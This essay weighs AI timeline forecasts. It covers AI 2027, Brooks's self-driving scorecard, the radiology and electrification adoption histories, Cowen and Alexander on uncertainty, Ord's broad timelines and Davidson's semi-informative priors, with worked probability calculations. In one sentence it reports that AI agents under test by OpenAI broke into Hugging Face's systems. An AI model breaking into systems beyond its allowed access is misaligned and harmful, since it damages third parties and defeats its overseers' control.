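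In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the AI Futures Project was right to shorten its timelines but went too far. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what AI companies had been saying for months. The question is fair because forecasters who shift their timelines by more than a year after one report were either ignoring earlier evidence or are now relying too heavily on an uncertain estimate.

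### A five-year forecast

Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described AI's future development year by year. The AI 2027 website credits the essay with predicting $100 million training runs, American restrictions on chip exports, and models that reason step by step and improve with more computation per answer, but also says it got many things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the essay as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after he wrote it.

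Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is more impressive than most of the old forecasts, because it made specific claims about a fast-moving field when few people were saying the same things. But it is hard to score. Kokotajlo told a story without attaching a probability to each event, so his calibration is unknown. The favourable verdict also comes from Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027. And people remember the essay because it turned out well, which is the selection problem that Karnofsky tried to avoid with the Big Three. A fair comparison would include forgotten scenarios from 2021.

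Other forecasters with a similar outlook have overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding reasonable arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours.

The essay also ends in 2026, before AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but didn't publish one until AI 2027. His success is good evidence that he understands how AI companies build and improve language models. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict what happens once AI does most of the research, because none of his correct predictions depended on that.

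AI 2027's record so far has the same limit. Someone who expected steady rapid progress, with no runaway feedback, would have made much the same predictions for 2025. Stretching the scenario to match the observed pace also assumes that its later stages will slip in proportion to the earlier ones. They could easily slip by much more if good research judgment is harder to automate than coding, or by less if the feedback is stronger than in the scenario. METR's review of Anthropic is more relevant to those stages than any of the benchmark scores, but it is one uncertain estimate from one company. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even by the end of the year it would be hard to say with much confidence whether AI's rapid takeoff would begin in 2027.

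## Forecasts of capability and forecasts of adoption

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 mostly on its capability forecasts, which are about what AI systems can do. Adoption forecasts are about how widely people will use a technology and with what effect. If people are better at forecasting capability than adoption, a good record on AI's abilities is weak evidence that the same forecasters know when AI will change the economy.

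Muehlhauser already had this impression before his 2019 search, writing in *Futurism's Track Record* that respectable opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become feasible. He adds that futurists judge feasibility much better but often expect things too soon. Like everyone else, they are poor at predicting which inventions will sell and what a technology's long-term social consequences will be.

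One of his readers cited airships. People had the idea in the late 17th century and a prototype flew in the mid-19th, so the idea was feasible. But by this reader's account, nearly everyone who wrote about how airships would change the world was wrong. Airships couldn't capture cities or sink navies, because of limits such as wind drag and frame strength.

The evidence for Muehlhauser's impression is thin. He formed it by tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention, and he noted that a systematic survey would be expensive. Albright sorted old forecasts by field and Arb sorted them by difficulty, so neither scored capability and adoption separately.

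Feasibility is also an easier test, because an undated forecast that something will be possible can come true but can hardly ever fail. For technologies that nobody had built yet, Muehlhauser looked at whether informed opinion was moving towards the forecasters, and so he counted AGI in favour of early believers such as Good. Using his impression to defend forecasts about AI is therefore partly circular.

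### Self-driving cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded a company that has sold millions of cleaning robots, has kept a public scorecard of his forecasts since 1 January 2018. He published dated predictions that day about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He mostly predicted that a development would happen no earlier than a certain year, because many people around him expected it much sooner.

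Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also reviews twenty predictions about self-driving cars that company executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true, even late.

His own predictions did better, though not always for the reasons he expected.

| Brooks's 2018 prediction | No earlier than | What has happened |
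|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities by September 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| A driverless taxi that goes wherever passengers want within part of a city | 2032 | Waymo's service looked like this by the start of 2025 |

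Opinion on the taxis has changed quickly. General Motors suspended its Cruise taxis in late 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) described the sceptics as vindicated. But by September 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was running driverless taxis in 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator data to show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

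Whether this fulfils the old promises depends on what "driverless" means. The executives promised cars that would need no human help, and nobody has delivered a taxi that meets that standard yet. Waymo has remote staff who can give a car instructions when its software can't work out what to do, and it pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked busy junctions. If "driverless" allows for this kind of help, Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic about the last prediction in the table.

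Brooks uses the looser definition for the 50-city prediction, which makes it harder for him to be right. In mid-2026 he declared the prediction correct about 18 months early (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks 2026). He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and didn't see how it could then grow fivefold in 2027.

But Waymo had already passed ten by September. If the number of cities kept multiplying at the rate of those eight months, it would reach 50 around the middle of 2027. If Waymo instead kept adding nine cities every eight months, it would take until 2029. Brooks may well be right, but he declared the result too early. An adoption forecaster has to guess how the growth rate will change as well as measure what it is now.

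A "no earlier than" prediction also favors a cautious forecaster, because it counts as correct even if the event never happens. For example, Brooks predicted that no major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area before 2027. He marks this as correct, although he also expected some city to do it by 2031, which now looks very unlikely. He admits he was a little too optimistic overall. He also missed the very fast adoption of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, growing about 38% a year.

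For most of those years, self-driving cars couldn't handle unusual situations well enough, so the capability itself was late. Electric cars are a clearer example of a technology that worked but that people were slow to use. In 2024 they made up 89% of new cars in Norway and about 8% in the United States, and Brooks largely credits Norway's taxes on petrol cars. A forecaster could not have predicted both figures from knowledge of the cars alone.

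### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural nets, said at a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Gans, who was there, recalls that the other speakers on stage didn't object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the reading of scans, from his advice about training, which depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise.

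The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

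Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. Even that narrower prediction is hard to score. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most look for a single condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. So AI beat doctors on some tests well within five years, but it couldn't read the full range of scans in an ordinary hospital. Some of what looks like slow adoption is therefore a lack of capability that the tests didn't reveal.

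Other obstacles would remain even if the models were better. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, which would make insurance and regulation the more important obstacles.

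The head of New York City's public hospitals agrees that the technology isn't the obstacle. He said AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. Neither he nor the article's author is neutral, since hospitals would save money on staff and the author works for a company that sells to radiologists.

Widespread use doesn't guarantee an effect either. American regulators approved software for checking mammograms in 1998, and Medicare paid radiologists extra to use it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet in a study of 43 clinics, those that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Someone who correctly forecast that most radiologists would use such software would probably have been wrong to conclude that it would save lives.

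### Electric power in factories

The economic historian Paul David wrote the best-known study of slow adoption. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient (History News Network, *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*). David (1989) joked that people at the time could have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Electric lighting and motors didn't reach 50% adoption until the 1920s.

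*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's main explanation. Factories built around steam or water power still worked, so it didn't pay to replace them. A single steam engine usually drove a whole production line. At first, owners who bought an electric motor changed little else. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole factory.

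David (1990) argued to economists that computers would follow a similar path to electricity, citing an estimate that only 10% of the world's businesses were using computers. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, so he was right to expect a delay. But he also found that computers had spread faster than electric power had at a comparable stage. The productivity gains from computers came about 25 years after the first microprocessor, and those from electricity about 40 years after the first power stations.

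Treating 40 years as the normal delay would therefore be a mistake. AI should spread faster than electric power did, at least in offices, because people can use it on computers they already own. Electricity also wasn't the only cause of the 1920s productivity surge, so even a perfect forecast of electrification might have missed the surge's timing. David and Gavin Wright reject a purely technological explanation in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

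### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor build on this history in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They divide the process into stages that move at different speeds. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate them with programming:

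- Invention produces a new method, such as a large language model.
- Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- Diffusion begins with early users, such as people who make simple apps for themselves, and continues as people and organisations change how they work.

Benchmarks mostly measure capability rather than adoption. A model can improve greatly in a year while companies are still working out how to use the previous version, and regulators may take even longer.

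Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI is improving quickly. In May 2026 Google claimed that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, they and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code. They still considered the result further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

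*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair for a forecast covering several decades. A sufficiently capable AI could help a company build products and reorganise its work, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. That help would shorten some delays in adoption, though it wouldn't make regulators approve AI diagnoses or insurers cover them.

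*Lab vs. Life* asks whether AI has to learn from use in the real world. Waymo has improved slowly over about 20 years, because it has to test each step on real roads. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. Coding and mathematics look more like chess, because a computer can check many of the answers, while radiology looks more like driving. The essay's timescale of decades is therefore more convincing for hospitals than for software companies.

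### Adoption in 2026

Even in software, more activity hasn't led to a proportional increase in finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it.

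Adoption by American companies is also fairly slow. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of use, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor in each period. If *p* is the share of companies using AI, the odds rose from 0.18/0.82 to 0.22/0.78 in eight months, or by about 28%. At that rate, half of companies would be using AI around the end of 2029 and 90% around 2035. This extrapolation is rough, since two rounded figures can't establish the shape of the curve, but adoption at this rate would be much faster than the spread of electric motors and much slower than the shortest AI timelines.

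By other measures, adoption looks much faster, and few technologies have gained so many users or so much revenue so quickly. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026).

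These figures are compatible because they measure different things. By Narayanan's figures, the 40% of adults who used generative AI did so for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. A company counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or the company has rebuilt its business around it. Revenue can also grow quickly if a few customers, such as software companies, spend much more. The revenue is good evidence that some people find AI very useful, but it doesn't show that most workplaces have changed.

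### What "transformative" measures

Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI is about effects, but two of the three conditions in his detailed test are mainly about ability, so AI could meet them before anyone used it widely. Ord's threshold requires both an ability and an effect.

Forecasts of capability and forecasts of adoption could differ greatly. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to reach the required ability in 2030, 2035 or 2045, and that large economic effects are equally likely to follow 3 or 15 years later. If the delay doesn't depend on the date, there is a 67% chance that AI has the ability by 2040 but a 33% chance that it has had the effects by then. Two people who share these assumptions could seem to disagree strongly if one quoted the first figure and the other quoted the second.

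It would be clearer to forecast separately when AI will reach the required ability and how long companies will then take to adopt it. That delay might be shorter if AI arrives late, because companies will have had more time to prepare, or if AI is good enough to help them adopt it. The history of electricity and computers is evidence about the delay, but it can't show when AI will reach the required ability.

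### Does slow adoption give people more time?

If AI takes decades to spread, governments should have longer to respond. This is a good argument about jobs and economic growth. Ten years after Hinton's warning, there is still a shortage of radiologists, and a medical student who ignored him has had time to qualify and start a well-paid career. If adoption speeds up, employment figures and company surveys should provide some warning.

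The argument is much weaker for harms that need only a few AI systems. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, for example, doesn't need the hospital to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, so they use a separate argument about misuse, which depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but thinks the dangers could justify extraordinary measures, such as preventing companies from releasing some models. They reply that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that rivals can catch up within months, so restrictions would keep failing. They would rather spread defences across society. But slow adoption makes this harder, because thousands of organisations have to install those defences while an attacker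 can use a new model at once.

Some AI incidents in 2026 caused harm without wide adoption of AI agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses this breach and two later disclosures, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. But access to AI isn't always enough to do damage, as the beginners in Active Site's virus trial showed.

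Slow adoption in the wider economy is also weak evidence that AI developers will be slow to use AI to build more AI. Developers can use a new model internally before they have a product, a customer or an insurer for it. Surveys of ordinary companies don't measure how quickly this internal use is growing, and OpenAI's use of AI for its own coding has grown far faster than AI use at those companies. Shortages of chips and electricity could still slow developers down, but those limits have little to do with how fast hospitals or factories adopt AI.

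## Does humility imply long timelines?

People who doubt that transformative AI is near often point to the poor record of technology forecasts. They argue that nobody should therefore believe a forecast that AI will transform the world by 2030, and that transformative AI is probably still a long way off.

The record is a good reason to distrust a confident date. But distrusting a forecast of 2030 means moving some probability to other years, which could be earlier, such as 2027, or later, such as 2035 or 2060. Someone who moves all of it to later years must also believe that transformative AI is far off unless there is good evidence that it is near. That belief may be sensible, but it needs its own argument, because bad forecasters can be wrong in either direction.

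### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

In 2023 two bloggers argued over a similar step, from "nobody can predict this" to "it will probably be all right". One was the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution, he writes that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea what they would bring. Printing made modern science possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he would still choose to have it. He thinks AI is a change of this kind, so the right response to predictions of catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He considers human extinction a distant possibility, like every other future that people imagine.

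Cowen also argues that the longer thoughtful people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic and fearful they become. In his view, destroying is easier than creating, so stories about destruction are easy to tell, while it is hard to foresee how a society will hold together. This is a plausible source of bias, but it bears more on how dangerous people expect AI to be than on when they expect it to arrive.

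Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea how AI will go, it will be fine. Alexander says people had made the same mistake about AI timelines for years, although something can be close even if nobody knows when it will come. He argues that if astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, not knowing what would happen would be no reason to relax.

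Alexander then looks for a better argument behind Cowen's. One possibility is that no major invention has killed everyone so far, so we should assume AI won't either. But one could also say that more intelligent human species have repeatedly wiped out their predecessors, which makes the base rate close to 100%. Another possibility is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%. But anyone can think up more outcomes, and there is no reason to consider them equally likely.

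Counting possibilities can mislead people about dates too. A forecast of 2029 sounds far-fetched because any single year is an unlikely date for transformative AI, but the same is true of 2071. If transformative AI were certain to arrive within a century and every year were equally likely, there would still be a 10% chance of it arriving in the next ten years.

Alexander is right that some possibilities may be much less distant than others, but he isn't entirely fair to Cowen. Cowen expects the relative calm of recent decades to end whatever anyone does about AI, so he is comparing AI's unknown risks with the unknown risks of going without it. Alexander doesn't answer that part of his argument. Cowen also supports AI safety work and has funded some of it. And he is deeply humble about AI but still expects radical change fairly soon.

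Alexander's own rule for total ignorance doesn't work well for dates. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That would mean a 50% chance that AI arrives by 2030 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2040, which leaves no chance that it arrives in between.

A better view, from a reader's comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, is that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

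### What a wider range does to the odds

Toby Ord makes much the same argument about dates in an essay published with Forethought in March 2026. He says people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. Ord says that to hold a narrow range, you have to think your equally capable opponents are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, when in fact they do half the time.

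We can calculate what a broader range does. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of ten years from now. One has an 80% interval of 5 to 20 years, and the other is less sure and has an interval of 2.5 to 40 years. Assume that both distributions are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The chance that AI arrives within *T* years is then

*P* = Φ(ln(*T*/10)/*σ*)

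Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and *σ* is the width of the distribution, which is 0.54 for the narrow range and 1.08 for the wide one.

| AI arrives within | Interval of 5–20 years | Interval of 2.5–40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1% | 13% |
| 5 years | 10% | 26% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 90% | 74% |
| 30 years | 98% | 85% |

The less confident forecaster gives transformative AI about ten times the chance of arriving within three years that the more confident forecaster does. The less confident forecaster also gives a higher chance that it takes more than 30 years, 15% rather than 2%. So if the median stays the same, a humbler forecast gives more probability to both very early and very late arrival.

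This change raises the average wait from about 12 years to 18, because a few very long waits pull the average up. It also brings the most likely date closer, from about seven and a half years ahead to three. Someone could therefore use the same distribution to argue that uncertainty favours late dates, by quoting the average, or early dates, by quoting the most likely date.

Real forecasts are even wider than this. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. AI 2027's main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for short timelines, but his distribution is also wide. As Ord describes it, it has a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then.

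Ord suggests that a policymaker who listened to Kokotajlo explain his forecast would conclude that he has no idea when transformative AI will arrive. Ord admits that this undersells the forecast, since Kokotajlo put at least half of his probability within five years and Ord puts only about a fifth there. But their intervals are similarly wide in proportion. The late end of Ord's is about 33 times as far away as the early end, and the late end of Kokotajlo's is at least 25 times as far away. Since they are about equally unsure, humility can't explain why Ord's median is eight years later, though their definitions may account for some of the difference.

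Ord's argument from disagreement also leaves open whose opinions count. Averaging the forecasts of AI company staff would give an earlier median than averaging those of a broad panel of experts, so a forecaster who takes every chosen expert seriously can still be misled by a poor choice of experts. Someone with strong evidence that others haven't seen may also be right to keep a narrower range, though few people can show they have such evidence about AI.

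### Reasons to start from a late date

The best defence of inferring long timelines from humility is that people should start by strongly expecting things to stay as they are. If forecasts of change are worth little, we fall back on that expectation. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a sharp version of this argument against people who consider it arbitrary to estimate the rate of change from historical trends. It says these people offer no other basis for an estimate and "only appeal to uncertainty".

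The forecasting record gives some support to the rule of predicting "no change". In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, individual forecasters did not beat it. But the rule works best over short periods. In Tetlock's study, its error on both nuclear proliferation and borders was more than twice as large for 25-year forecasts as for five-year ones. It is therefore much safer to use the rule to predict that AI won't transform the world next year than to predict that it won't do so by 2050.

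*Red-teaming existential risk from AI* applies the same idea to danger. It argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates of the threat from technology should start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero. A low starting estimate is reasonable, but it should be above zero, because under the rules of probability no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero. The paper's objection to forecasts beyond five years also applies to a forecast that nothing will happen.

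A second defence concerns the burden of proof. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen thinks the people who fear that AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk. This is a respectable rule for when governments should restrict people, but it doesn't settle what anyone should believe. A court acquits a defendant who is 70% likely to be guilty, and nobody concludes that the defendant is certainly innocent. The burden can also fall on the other side, as when regulators require a drug company to show that its product is safe.

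Alexander's example of confusing the two comes from early in the coronavirus pandemic. As he tells it, doctors found no studies on whether the virus could spread between people, announced that there was no evidence that it could, and took this as a reason to assume that it couldn't, even though there was no evidence for that either.

Many people have also announced technological revolutions that didn't arrive, including several founders of AI research. Those failures are a good reason to ignore the next announcement, but ignoring it leaves our earlier estimate unchanged. If the chance of transformative AI within ten years is 10%, and somebody says it is imminent every decade whether or not it is, the announcements provide no information and the chance is still 10%. An announcement would lower the chance only if people were less likely to make one when transformative AI was close, which is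 hard to believe.

The failures also matter because every year of research that doesn't produce transformative AI is some evidence that it is hard to build. We can estimate how much this evidence should count.

### Seventy years without AGI

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability they should give to AGI in the years ahead.

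As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each year as a trial with the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. The forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after every failure. If the guess for the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is

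*P* = *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

A simpler rule, which the mathematician Laplace proposed for cases of complete ignorance, sets *N* at 2. Davidson rejects it because it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years. Using months instead of years would have raised that to 99%, so even a rule meant for complete ignorance gives results that depend on how one divides up time.

He prefers a starting guess of about 1/300, based on several reference classes. He considers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant class. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but he adjusts for having listed only successes. He also looks at famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about one in 170 each year, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He regards all these arguments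 as fairly weak and would accept anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

By the end of 2026, people will have tried and failed to build AGI for 70 years. With a starting guess of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%.

| Guess for the first year | Next ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 6% |

These long timelines come from a careful attempt to assume very little, so anyone who thinks humility favours a late date can fairly cite them.

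But the seventy failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who started at 1/300 would have seen an 81% chance of reaching 2026 without AGI, so its absence is unsurprising. The low figure comes mostly from the starting guess, which implies an even chance that AGI would take about 300 years or more. To get the ten-year chance below 1%, one would have had to believe in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than 900 years.

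A sceptic could start the count earlier, since people have always wanted to automate their work. When Davidson counts from 5000 BC and weights every year equally, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 falls from about 4% to 0.2%. But there was very little technological progress in most of those years. When he weights each year by the amount of progress made in it, the chance rises to about 3%.

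### Counting computation instead of years

A year is only one way to define a trial. Treating every year as an equal attempt is odd, because AI research in 1960 meant a few people with slow computers, and companies now spend billions of dollars on it. Davidson also defines trials by growth in research effort and in the computation used for the largest AI system. In 2021 his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computation. His overall estimate was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

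We can update one of his calculations. He assumes that the total amount of research ever done in a typical field doubles about every 16 years. He treats five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research, partly based on the same image recognition study that Cotra used. Each doubling of computation therefore counts as about 3.3 ordinary years of research.

- Between 1956, when he assumes that a developer spent $1 on computing, and the training of GPT-3 in 2020, computation doubled about 59 times. If the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since then, they have doubled another 11 times. The 70 doublings count as about 230 ordinary years of failure.
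- At the same rate, the next ten years will bring about 18 more doublings, which count as about 61 ordinary years.
- The chance of AGI in those ten years is then about 61/(300 + 230 + 61 − 1), or 10%.

That is four times the estimate from counting years, even though the model now includes more than three times as much failure. But the higher estimate depends on continued growth. If spending stopped rising and training runs doubled only every two and a half years, as computing became cheaper, the chance would be 2.4%, slightly less than the estimate from counting years.

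Davidson also considers a prior over the amount of computation AGI needs. It assumes that AGI needs at least 10²¹ operations, about what a brain does in two weeks, and gives an 80% chance that AGI needs no more than evolution used, about 10⁴¹. Each of the 20 factors of ten in between gets 4%. On the same growth figures, training runs had covered nearly six of those factors by 2026 and would cover between five and six more in the next decade. Given that nobody has built AGI yet, the chance of it in that decade is about 29%.

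So someone can profess ignorance about the year and get 2.6%, or profess ignorance about the computation required and get 29%. Neither is obviously the humbler choice. I think counting computation is better than counting years if computation drives progress, and the recent history of AI suggests it does. But the 29% also depends on an upper limit taken from a very rough estimate of how much computation evolution used, so it involves more assumptions than it seems to.

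All these versions leave out evidence of how capable AI already is. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were then far from AGI. In 2026, when AI agents can finish programming tasks that take a person many hours, the omission more likely makes the figures too low. A humble forecaster may give such evidence limited weight, since nobody knows how far AI still is from AGI, but has no reason to ignore it.

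### Who should move, and which way

Humility moves a forecaster towards what they would have believed without their own theory about AI. The next table shows the chance of AGI within ten years for three people who give equal weight to that fallback and their own view.

| Own estimate | Fallback of 2.6% (years) | Fallback of 10% (computation) | Fallback of 29% (computation required) |
|---|---|---|---|
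| 90% | 46% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 26% | 30% | 40% |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 15% |

Someone who is nearly sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years should shift their forecast later, whichever fallback they choose. This applies to people who treat AI 2027 as a timetable, and probably to anyone who puts most of their probability on a single year. Someone who is nearly sure that transformative AI won't arrive before 2060 should shift their forecast earlier, and by a lot if they accept either of the priors based on computation.

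Humility about forecasting doesn't by itself imply longer or shorter timelines for people whose estimates fall in the middle. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, for example, gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Counting calendar years would lower that estimate, while spreading uncertainty over the computation required would raise it.

The cautious fallback can also change without anyone noticing. Today's cautious date would have sounded reckless not long ago. In an essay Ord cites, Helen Toner observes that people with "long" timelines used to see no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, if it arrived this century at all. Many now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

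### Planning for a wide range

Forethought's essay is mostly about how to act under this uncertainty. Ord expects some government ministers to hear that experts consider a wide range of dates credible and conclude that they can plan for whichever date they prefer. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

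Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world will be least ready. He reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

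He gives different advice to people who already work on AI risk. He suspects that many of them have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and are betting on it. If AI comes in 2035, the leading companies, governments and attitudes to regulation may be different, so plans that depend on today's details will be worth less. People who have loudly predicted an earlier date may also have lost credibility by then.

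Ord thinks these people undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding an organisation, training students or starting a field of research. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, which lowers the book's expected value by 20%. That is a small loss if the book would do several times as much good as a quicker project. He grants that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours acting sooner. Even so, he guesses that a five-to-ten-year project would be someone's best option about half the time.

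This part of Ord's advice depends on both his median and the width of his range. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 would more likely than not come too late, and so lose more than half its expected value. It could still be worth writing if it were three times as useful as anything its author could finish sooner, but many projects that pass Ord's test would fail this stricter one.
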